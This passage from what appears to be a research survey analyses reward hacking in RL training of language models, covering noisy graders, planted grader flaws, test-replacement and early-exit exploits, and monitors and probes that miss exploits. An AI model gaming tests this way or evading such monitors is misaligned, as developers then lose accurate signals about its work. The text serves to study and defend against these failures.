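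Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied which grading errors occurred together. They trained models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In every noisy setting below, each test result had a 10 percent chance of flipping. Each cell gives the best score, then the final score.

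| Unit that flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900, 0.884 | 0.905, 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891, 0.883 | 0.900, 0.895 |
| One test, for every program in the group | 0.893, 0.881 | 0.891, 0.869 |
| All results for one program | 0.864, 0.863 | 0.866, 0.835 |
| One result for one program | 0.854, 0.852 | 0.875, 0.864 |

Flips shared by the whole group did little damage, while flips applied to each program separately lowered the best score by about 3 to 5 points. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite and flipped whole questions because they thought separate flips would only slow convergence. Plesner and colleagues' results are weak evidence against that view because the separate-flip settings had only one or two runs per model.

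Grading errors that flip all the verdicts in a group together preserve more of the training signal than errors that flip each verdict separately, both for honest work and for exploits. Reversing every verdict turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability d, the average advantage is (1 − d)A − dA = (1 − 2d)A, so every advantage is scaled by the same factor and the ranking within the group survives. Separate flips scramble the ranking and also increase the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. For example, if a group contains one early-exit exploit and seven failures, flipping the whole group with probability 0.2 leaves the exploit with an average advantage of +1.59, compared with +1.26 when each verdict is flipped separately with the same probability.

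With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent, then dropped substantially at 40 percent and above. Plesner and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a tolerance threshold. At 20 percent noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They also redrew the flips each time a problem came up, so a problem graded wrongly on one pass was usually graded correctly on the next. The experiment did not cover flaws in a test harness, which produce the same wrong verdict on every pass.

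Errors in deployed checkers are partly shared within a group and partly independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a within-group correlation of 0.53 in verifier errors on outputs from Qwen2.5 models. The correlation was linked to the form of the answer, such as the notation it requires. Gupta and Joshi caution that shared prompt difficulty may account for part of it.

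### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, a formula can undo the noise on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two such corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward with

(reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

where FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects. Suppose the grader accepts 10 percent of wrong outputs and rejects 30 percent of correct ones. An accepted output then gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets about −0.17. Correct outputs average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, as they would under a perfect grader.

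The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights accepted outputs by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, which are +0.3 and −0.7 in the example. For correct outputs, these weights cancel on average, so the net effect is to make wrong outputs less likely. This avoids the main weakness of the backward formula, which divides by a number that approaches zero when errors are frequent, making the updates erratic. To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues used a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

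The backward formula only shifts and rescales the rewards, so in GRPO the normalisation that follows cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update, in place of the normalised advantages. Under synthetic noise, both corrections brought small models close to the results of training on correct rewards. With real verifiers the gains were modest. Gupta and Joshi put them at 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward.

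Both corrections assume that errors are random. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content, and an exploit is an extreme case of this. If the grader scores an early exit as a correct program and then adds noise, the correction raises the early exit's average reward back to 1, so the model learns the exploit faster, along with everything else.

### When a delay becomes a lasting loss

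The "rate, not fate" claim assumes unlimited training, but real runs have a budget. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained at J = 0.3 had gained less than half as much as the cleanly trained policy when the budget ran out.

A KL penalty can make the loss of accuracy permanent, because training settles where the penalty and the reward balance, and noise weakens only the reward. Suppose a reference model is wrong half the time, and training with the penalty on perfect verdicts would leave the policy wrong 7 percent of the time. In Rad and colleagues' equation for this case, flipping a quarter of the verdicts raises that error rate to about 18 percent, and more training does not lower it.

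Gupta and Joshi's survey describes experiments in which El Mansouri and colleagues trained models with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Randomly flipping grades lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Some of the loss may come from the lack of clipping, a limit on how much one update can change an output's probability. A short test that restored clipping raised the score with flipped grades by about 6 points.

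Noise can also damage abilities outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' runs without noise correction, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics saw its score on ARC-C, a test of school science, fall from 73.9 to 43.9 percent.

Model families also respond differently to wrong answer keys. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answers for some prompts with the model's own most frequent wrong answer out of 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but generalised worse, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers. These errors stayed fixed throughout training, so a policy could fit them, unlike random flips.

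### Gains from random rewards

An extreme example of Qwen models' high tolerance comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with its outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The improvement is puzzling because the equation predicts no systematic gain when J is zero, as it was here. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

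Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they argue strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped models, including a Llama model, on some non-mathematical tasks when they were already good at that type of task. It concludes that prior skill matters and that contamination is not the whole explanation. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, and the dispute remains open.

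A higher MATH-500 score is therefore poor evidence that a Qwen model learned from its rewards. This concern applies to the 72 percent that Lv and colleagues reported, but their run with half of the questions flipped is a partial check. Its rewards were equally uninformative and it collapsed, so the success with 40 percent flipped probably did depend on the signal left in the rewards.

### The structure of an error and its rate

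Lv and colleagues also ran an experiment without random errors, in which the reward depended only on how many of 40 reasoning phrases, such as "we know that", appeared in the output, and not on the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21 percent, almost as high as with 40 percent of rewards flipped, and then declined. The grader applied its rule perfectly, and the model learned to exploit it by revisiting finished reasoning from new angles, which added more of the phrases and avoided a penalty for repetition. It kept doing this until it ran out of space before giving an answer.

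Plesner and colleagues saw a similar divergence when language models replaced the tests and predicted whether each program would pass. Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 when trained on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues did one run per judge, and they do not claim to have identified a particular exploit.

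Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, published in October 2026, concluded that the structure of an error generally matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the grader accepted wrong outputs that the policy could learn to produce, learning plateaued or collapsed, sometimes even when the initial error rate was low. Systematic errors outside the policy's control had effects between these two. For example, wrong answer keys drawn from a model's own mistakes lowered scores by 1.5 points when they covered 10 percent of the problems and by 9.8 points when they covered all of them. The survey compares the direction of effects but not their size, because the studies differ too much in models and budgets. Its evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

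## Exploits that pay only some of the time

Most studies of exploits reward the exploit every time, and studies of random error flip the grader's verdicts regardless of the output. Egashira and colleagues also tested exploits that are rewarded only some of the time. They planted flaws in a grader and trained models with exploits of those flaws always rewarded, then repeated the training with the same exploits rewarded 80 or 50 percent of the time. This is the most direct test so far of whether an exploit must be rewarded consistently to spread.

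### Planted flaws in an arithmetic grader

The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated the problems, so the researchers could check every answer exactly and never had to reuse a problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, using 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem. At the chosen difficulty, both models started at a reward of roughly 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with an accurate grader.

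Each flaw had a trigger, a property that made the grader accept a wrong answer. One grader accepted any output that contained the word "python", and another accepted any output that contained "Certainly". Two more accepted wrong answers within 10 percent or 100 percent of the correct value. The table shows how often each model solved a new problem in one attempt (pass@1).

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
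|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100 percent | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models lost 3 to 6 points when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 16 to 43 points with the near-miss graders. Within about 50 steps, the near-miss graders were accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave, so most groups had uniform rewards and training stalled.

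The two keywords had very different effects. Models that learned to say "Certainly" began their answers with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. Models that learned to say "python" changed their whole way of answering. They wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output, and their answers were almost always wrong.

The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. One exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that never produced the word "python" during training. It learned as if the grader were accurate, because training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never samples.

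### Conditional advantage

To explain why one keyword ruins a model and another only holds it back, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage an accurate grader would give output y. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be correct more often than other outputs for the same problem, and negative if they tend to be correct less often.

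They tested the idea on about 60 three-token phrases, each of which appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the untrained model's outputs. In each run, one phrase served as the trigger and always paid. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
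| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off early. With "Reason step by", which was common and had a negative conditional advantage, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage as "Reason step by" but was half as common. That phrase died out, and the model learned arithmetic almost as well as it did with an accurate grader.

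Comparing reward rates alone doesn't easily explain the "let me verify" run, because a trigger that always earns reward should keep becoming more common until honest work never fails. The influence that Moya and colleagues describe may explain the result, since what the policy learned from correct answers could have suppressed the phrase faster than the phrase's own reward reinforced it. Each phrase had only one run, so the result could also be due to chance.

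In Gupta and Joshi's summary of these results, the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the trigger's initial frequency. Neither quantity depends on how often the flawed grader rewards the exploit.

### The same triggers at 80 and 50 percent

In an appendix, Egashira and colleagues kept the triggers but made the flawed grader accept a triggering output only with a set probability. At 100 percent, the trigger "python" had destroyed both models' ability to do arithmetic. At 80 percent, it greatly delayed learning, but neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's performance at first fell just as it had at 100 percent, then began to recover after about step 100, but it ended below the level reached with an accurate grader. At 50 percent, neither model learned the exploit, and both learned only slightly more slowly than with an accurate grader.

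"Certainly" and the near misses, which had made accuracy level off too early, also did less harm when they were rewarded less often. Their harm shrank gradually, whereas training with "python" went from collapsing to nearly normal.

Conditional advantage cannot explain this, because it depends on whether outputs are truly correct and so starts out the same for "python" at all three reward rates. The initial frequency of "python" is also the same.

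### Honest success as the moving threshold

Comparing the pay rate q with the honest pass rate s offers an explanation. Before training, honest attempts succeeded about 20 percent of the time, so the "python" exploit had the higher reward at all three pay rates. The higher the pay rate, the more honest attempts had to improve to overtake the exploit. At q = 0.5, Qwen had to make about 45 percent of the improvement that accurate grading eventually produced. At q = 0.8, it had to make about 91 percent of that improvement, and OLMo about 83 percent. At q = 1, honest attempts could not overtake the exploit in either model.

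On this account, the exploit at 50 percent had little time to grow from a low starting frequency, and honest work passed it before it became common. At 80 percent it had much more time, which fits the initial fall of the Qwen run.

The recovery needs further explanation, because a policy that mostly writes fake programs gets little practice at arithmetic. A fake program earns a reward every time if its made-up output happens to be right, and 80 percent of the time if it is wrong. This 0.2 difference favours correct answers even when every output contains the keyword. If wrong outputs were also rewarded every time, the difference would be zero. The 80 percent rate also keeps the updates going, because groups made up entirely of exploits still often have mixed rewards.

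The same reasoning covers "Certainly". Once every output contains the word, a grader that pays for it half the time is identical to one that accepts half of all wrong answers at random. Models trained with that random grader solved 82 and 87 percent of problems. But the word itself has no reason to disappear. An honest attempt that also contains it earns a reward with probability

s + (1 − s)q

which is 0.75 if s and q are both 0.5. Adding the word helps as long as some honest attempts fail. A lower pay rate can therefore restore accuracy without removing a harmless trigger. "Python" was different, presumably because the models could not easily separate the word from the fake programs.

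All of this is inferred from the update rule. Egashira and colleagues report the intermittent runs without explaining them, and they did not vary the success rate of honest solutions independently of how often the exploit was rewarded. A direct test would use harder problems, on which training with accurate rewards levels off at 60 percent success. The comparison predicts that an exploit rewarded 80 percent of the time would then persist, while one rewarded 50 percent of the time would eventually lose out to honest solutions.

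*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) forecasts which of 14 families of exploits against language-model judges a policy will adopt, by multiplying how often the starting policy produces each exploit by how often the judge accepts it. An exploit that makes up 1 percent of outputs and passes 40 percent of the time would be rewarded about once per step of 256 rollouts. This product matches the replicator equation's growth rate, p(q − m), when the mean reward m is close to zero, where p is the exploit's share of outputs and q is its acceptance rate. When honest work often succeeds, the product overstates the exploit's growth, especially for exploits with low acceptance rates.

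### Occasional trusted checks

A developer can also lower the average rate at which an exploit is rewarded by replacing the flawed grader with an accurate one on some training steps. If the flawed grader always rewards the exploit, using the accurate grader every tenth step lowers the average reward rate to 0.9, and using it every second step lowers it to 0.5.

When Egashira and colleagues tested a trigger that caused collapse, using an accurate grader every tenth step slowed the collapse only slightly, while using one every second step prevented it. The average rates at which the exploit was rewarded under these two schedules fit the results of the intermittent runs, where an exploit rewarded 80 percent of the time did serious harm and one rewarded 50 percent of the time did almost none.

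Alternating the graders is not the same as drawing each verdict at random, since all verdicts within a step come from one grader. A small example shows that the threshold can still be the same. Take a group of three exploits and one honest attempt, with an accurate grader in a fraction f of the steps:

| | Honest attempt succeeds | Honest attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed grader | All rewarded, no update | Honest attempt gets −1.73 |
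| Accurate grader | Honest attempt gets +1.73 | None rewarded, no update |

The honest attempt's average advantage is

1.73 × [f·s − (1 − f)(1 − s)] = 1.73 × (s + f − 1)

It is positive only if s, the success rate of honest attempts, is greater than 1 − f, the average rate at which the exploit is rewarded. If the grader is accurate only on every tenth step, honest attempts would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Qwen solved 85.6 percent of problems even after training entirely on accurate grades.

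When a trigger only made accuracy level off, using an accurate grader every tenth step undid most of the damage, though the trigger usually remained. Once every output contained the trigger, the flawed grader rewarded every output and so produced no updates. The models then learned only from the accurate steps, which improved their arithmetic and did not penalise the trigger.

Checking individual outputs is more flexible than replacing the grader for a whole step. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how best to allocate a limited number of these checks. The simplest method audits a random fraction f of the accepted outputs and cancels the reward of any exploit it finds, so an accepted exploit keeps its reward with probability 1 − f. A larger penalty can make up for rare audits. If the method audits a tenth of accepted outputs and gives each exploit it finds a reward of −9, the exploit's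 average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as if it had audited every output and cancelled the reward of every exploit. The drawback is that rewards swing widely from one group to the next.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* proposes starting audits with the groups in which the fewest outputs passed. In a programming environment, across three seeds, this order suppressed hacking with half the labels. This may be because GRPO gives an exploit its largest advantage when every other output in its group fails, so a check there removes the most reinforcement. The runs started from models that already used exploits in about a quarter of their outputs, so they tested whether audits can reverse an exploit that has begun to spread. In every version, the audit adds information about correctness that the flawed grader lacks.

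### Monitors that miss some exploits

Trusted checks take a lot of resources, so a developer may have to rely on a monitor that detects exploits imperfectly. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) measured how imperfect such a monitor can be in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 programming problems whose test harness called a function named `run_tests()`. A submission that defined its own `run_tests()` replaced the real tests. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the flaw, and before this training, the model tried to replace the tests in only 0.09 percent of its outputs.

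Without a monitor, the model found the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps it used the exploit in 79 percent of its answers to test problems. In another 14 percent it solved the problem correctly and replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers either penalized the rollouts that a monitor flagged or left them out of the update. The penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests. They ran each combination three times.

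With a monitor that was always right, the penalty reduced exploits to about 0 percent, and screening reduced them to 0.9 percent. When some of the monitor's verdicts were flipped at random to simulate 90 percent accuracy, one of the three runs with the penalty learned the exploit, and the average exploit rate was 15 percent. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80 percent accurate during training, yet no run with the probe's penalty learned the exploit.

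Accuracy is a poor summary of a monitor because it combines two rates with separate effects. The share of exploits the monitor catches determines how much reward exploits get, and the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags determines how much reward honest work gets. A language-model judge in the same study was correct about half the time but caught 85 to 95 percent of exploits. Penalizing the attempts it flagged still gave some protection against hacking, although the model being trained learned less programming than it did with the probe or the fully accurate monitor.

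### What a 90 percent accurate penalty leaves

The reward in this environment was 3 points for passing the tests plus 0.5 for usable formatting. An exploit that escapes the monitor earns 3.5, and one that the monitor catches earns 0.5. If the monitor is 90 percent accurate, the exploit earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, while a failed attempt earns 0.5. *Steering RL Training* uses this calculation to explain the run that learned the exploit.

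A follow-up by the same researchers, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), provides the comparison with honest attempts, which solved about 35 percent of problems when the exploit began to spread. Allowing for those that the monitor wrongly penalised, honest attempts earned about 1.25. The table extends this arithmetic to other monitor accuracies, assuming that the monitor errs equally often on exploits and honest attempts.

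| Monitor accuracy | Average reward of an exploit | Average reward of an honest attempt (35% solved) | Honest pass rate needed to match the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 100% |

With a monitor of accuracy a, an exploit is at a disadvantage only if the honest pass rate exceeds 2(1 − a). A monitor that is right half the time cannot distinguish exploits from honest outputs, so its row has the same threshold as training without a monitor. Even a monitor that is often wrong can put an exploit at a disadvantage, unlike the random flips of test results in the previous section, because its verdict depends on whether the output used the exploit.

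At 90 percent accuracy, honest attempts earn more on average, but one run out of three still learned the exploit. On problems that the policy never solves, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5, so an exploit worth 0.8 is still reinforced. The required pass rate of 20 percent was also about the untrained model's pass rate on these problems, which left no margin early in training. In the run that failed, the monitor missed a few exploits around step 50, which raised the exploit's average reward above the batch average. By about step 100, exploits made up a fifth of all rollouts.

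The result for the 70 percent monitor fits the table less well. Exploits should have earned much more reward than honest work, but only one penalty run at any accuracy ended with more than 20 percent hacking, and that run used the 90 percent monitor. There were only three runs of 200 steps each, and an exploit that starts at 0.09 percent of outputs appears only about once every four steps, so it may not have had time to spread. With ten seeds and 400 steps, Wong and colleagues found that more accurate monitors led to less hacking, as expected.

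In the follow-up too, weak penalties didn't stop the policy from learning the exploit. It learned the exploit when the penalty was half as large or the monitor seldom fired, despite occasionally losing reward. In a test before training, the strictest probe caught about 13 percent of exploits. At that rate, an exploit still earns 3.1 of its 3.5 points on average, and honest attempts would have to succeed about 88 percent of the time to earn as much.

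Real probes and judges generally protected the model no better than simulated monitors of equal or lower accuracy, whose errors were random flips, because the policy found forms of the exploit that the real monitors missed. An exploit can therefore be rewarded more often as training continues, even if the monitor never changes.

### Why screening is weaker than a penalty

Across all monitor accuracies in *Steering RL Training*, four screening runs and one penalty run ended with more than 20 percent hacking. Screening removes the exploits that the monitor catches from the update, but even if it removes 90 percent of them, each one it misses still earns the full 3.5 points, and nothing offsets that reward. With a penalty, an exploit that is caught and penalised stays in the group and can receive a negative advantage.

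Heavy screening also shrinks the batch. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of all rollouts, and the exploits it missed came to dominate the remaining updates.

Even a monitor that makes no errors can fail when it only screens. In the follow-up, the exploit broke out in four of ten runs despite perfect screening. The monitor counted an output as an exploit only if it replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. Correct programs that also replaced the tests were therefore rewarded, and replacing the tests became more common. The keyword survived under trusted checks in much the same way, because training reinforced behaviour that came with correct work. Test replacement can be reinforced through correct answers like this only if the check ignores the replacement itself.

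### Harder tasks and narrower evidence

Egashira and colleagues chose a task on which honest work ends up succeeding 86 to 94 percent of the time, so it can overtake an exploit that is rewarded 50 or even 80 percent of the time. On the Python problems that Rad and colleagues used, the model succeeded only 20.8 percent of the time, even after training with accurate grading. An exploit that worked 30 percent of the time on those problems would have been rewarded more often than honest work throughout training.

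Developers often make this worse by removing problems that the model always solves. Removing them makes sense because they produce no update, and *Steering RL Training* did so. But honest attempts fail most often on the remaining problems, so an unreliable exploit competes best there.

Wong and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty directly, without a monitor. On problems that the untrained model solved 20 percent of the time, every run learned to replace the tests. On an easier set, which it solved 49 percent of the time, 60 percent of runs did. Doubling the length of training on the easier set barely changed the result. Training should eventually favour a reliable exploit on either set, but early attempts to replace the tests could fail because the program did not pass even the model's own tests. On the easier set, more frequent honest success may have prevented some runs from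 practising the exploit until it worked.

The evidence on intermittent rewards is narrow. It covers two reward rates below 100 percent, one arithmetic task and models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The experiments with three seeds and with the 32-billion-parameter model repeated the main runs, in which the triggers always earned a reward. The researchers also planted the triggers themselves. In a deployed test suite, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* emphasises, it matters which tasks let wrong programs through, because a policy could learn to use an exploit only on those tasks.

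### Agents that can resubmit

An agent that works in a software environment can often submit a program, learn that it failed, and submit again. If one accepted submission is enough for the reward and the grader decides independently each time, an exploit with pay rate q succeeds within k tries with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Pay rate per submission | Within 3 tries | Within 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
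| 0.8 | 0.992 | 1.000 (rounded) |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.893 |
| 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.651 |

Honest attempts also benefit from retries, but usually less, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen solved 85.6 percent of problems in one attempt and 89.3 percent in five after accurate training. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved nearly every problem in five.

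An exploit that is rewarded half the time would have a 96.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. In the original experiment, which allowed one submission per rollout, honest work easily overtook that exploit. With five submissions, the exploit would stay ahead of Qwen's honest work and slightly ahead of OLMo's, which reached 95.4 percent in five attempts. Untrained models gain far more from honest retries than trained ones. Untrained Qwen went from 20.6 percent in one attempt to 60.6 percent in five. Resubmission would therefore help both strategies at first, and the exploit's lead would become hard to overcome only later in training, when the remaining honest failures are on problems the model cannot solve.

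The calculation holds only if each submission gets a fresh verdict. If the grader draws its tests at random but keeps the same draw for the whole episode, resubmitting the same exploit gains nothing. A monitor can have a similar effect if it ends the episode without reward as soon as it catches an exploit. If it catches half of them, the exploit's chance of earning reward stays at 0.5, no matter how many submissions the agent has left.

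## Exploits that work on many problems and exploits that work on few

An exploit that the grader always accepts earns the same reward as a correct solution, so the reward does not favor either. Which one becomes more common depends on how common each was before training and on what the policy learns from other problems. The same weights produce the answers to every problem, so an exploit that works everywhere gains probability from training on any of them, while one that works on a single problem loses probability whenever the policy samples it on another.

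### How accepted outputs can keep their proportions

For training with a KL penalty, a formula gives the policy with the best balance between reward and distance from the reference model. For each prompt, it sets

new probability of an output ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted output has the same reward, so the formula multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, uses an exploit 2 percent of the time and fails otherwise. With β = 0.2, the factor for accepted outputs is about 148. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the model answers correctly 79 percent of the time and uses the exploit 16 percent of the time. The exploit is eight times as common as before, but there are still five correct answers for every use of it.

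Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this optimum a filter and use it as the baseline for their experiments. They measure the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted output is wrong, calculated for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The filter leaves this fraction unchanged at any penalty strength.

Computing the share of exploits across all accepted outputs, rather than averaging each prompt's share, gives little weight to prompts that the model seldom passes. Training raises the pass rate on those prompts, and so their weight. If exploits are more common among their accepted outputs, the pooled share rises even when no prompt's own share has changed. In Li, Pandey and Chen's environment, this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 0.057.

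In practice, training often uses a weak KL penalty or none, and runs for a limited number of gradient steps. Even on a single prompt, plain gradient updates favour whichever accepted output is already more common, though this effect shrinks to zero as the pass rate approaches 1. It depends only on what the grader accepts for that prompt. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, there is also a second effect that depends on what the grader accepts for other prompts.

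### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li, Pandey and Chen studied the second effect in an environment small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The prompts were the 64 multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and an answer could be any string from 00 to 99. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one planted wrong answer, so it always accepted 1 in 99 of the possible wrong answers. They varied how many prompts had the same planted answer. At one extreme, each of the 64 prompts had a different one, and at the other, all 64 had the same one.

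After supervised training with planted answers making up 3 percent of the target, the starting model had an accuracy of 44 percent and a hack fraction of 0.128. The researchers then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using ten random seeds for each setting.

When each planted answer worked on only one prompt, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97 percent. When the same answer worked on every prompt, the hack fraction ended at 0.160 on average and accuracy at 84 percent. The filter predicts 0.128 in both cases.

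The ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was slightly below the starting value, so the average of 0.160 does not establish that training amplified the general exploit. At this learning rate, training reliably suppressed the narrow exploits but often failed to suppress the general one.

### Pushes from other prompts

Suppose the planted answer is "37". On a prompt that accepts it, "37" earns 1 and has an advantage of 1 − m, where m is the mean reward. On a prompt that rejects it, its advantage is −m. With shared weights, each of these updates also changes the probability of "37" on the other prompts. Let g be the share of the policy's uses of "37" that fall on accepting prompts. If all prompts have the same mean reward and affect one another equally, the net push on "37" is proportional to

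g(1 − m) − (1 − g)m = g − m

This is the earlier comparison of q with the mean reward, with g in place of q. If a quarter of the answer's uses are on prompts that accept it, the push is +0.15 when the mean reward is 0.1 and −0.35 when the mean reward reaches 0.6. Training can therefore spread such an exploit early in a run and remove it later. An exploit that works on every prompt has g = 1, so its push never turns negative.

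Training on other prompts reinforces a correct answer much less than it reinforces a general exploit, because most prompts need a different answer. Li, Pandey and Chen compared the weight changes that would make an answer more likely on different prompts, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The measure averaged 0.03 for correct answers and 0.29 for the planted answer that worked on every prompt. The general exploit therefore has an advantage over a correct answer with the same reward.

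The full formula weights each use by its probability and by how strongly an update there affects the prompt in question. It correctly predicted the direction of the cross-prompt effect in 93 percent of averages over prompts, but for only 70 percent of individual prompts. Other effects of shared weights were about as large as the one the formula describes.

To check that sharing one transformer across prompts was responsible, the researchers trained a separate copy on each prompt, starting every copy from the same weights. The number of prompts on which the grader accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when the grader accepted it on every prompt, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 96 percent.

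Another control changed the starting model so that it gave one wrong answer about equally often on every prompt. The verifier accepted this answer on some prompts and rejected it on the rest. Shared training suppressed the answer more than training with separate parameters did whenever the verifier rejected it on any prompts, even if it accepted it on half of them. The main experiment showed a more gradual change because supervised training had already taught the model which prompts each planted answer belonged to. When each prompt had a different planted answer, the model gave that answer 3.3 percent of the time where the verifier accepted it and 0.5 percent of the time elsewhere. A policy that can recognise the prompts where an answer is accepted avoids much of the suppression caused by training on the others.

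### Dependence on the learning rate

The comparison between narrow and general exploits held at every learning rate where training converged. Whether the hack fraction rose or fell from its starting value depended on the learning rate and the algorithm. The table shows the average change over ten seeds. The third row uses three times the learning rate of the main result, and the GRPO runs used groups of eight samples.

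| Algorithm and learning rate | Different answer for each prompt | Same answer for all 64 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO, 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| Plain gradient descent, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

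Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. At a learning rate of 0.003, it amplified the general exploit in all ten runs while suppressing the narrow ones. At 0.01, it amplified both kinds, and accuracy with the narrow exploits fell to 27.5 percent. With plain gradient descent, the general exploit took over completely and accuracy fell to zero.

Adding a KL penalty moved training back towards the filter, which did not always help. With narrow exploits, a penalty of β = 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting value and lowered final accuracy from 98 to 82 percent, because it preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed.

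These results come from a tiny model, and Li, Pandey and Chen planted the wrong answers through supervised training. An exploit that worked on many prompts was also the same string each time, whereas a language model can repeat a strategy in different words. They have not yet tested their account on language models.

### A missing test and an early exit

In real test suites, the early exit works on every task that uses the same harness, whereas a missing test case lets certain wrong programs pass on one task.

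In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave an early account of general exploits in a large training run. While training on programming tasks, a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini learned two exploits that worked across the training environments. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the test framework skip the tests. The researchers found both by having another model read its reasoning. The account shows that general exploits can spread in a production-scale run, but it includes no comparison run in which the same flaws affected only a few tasks.

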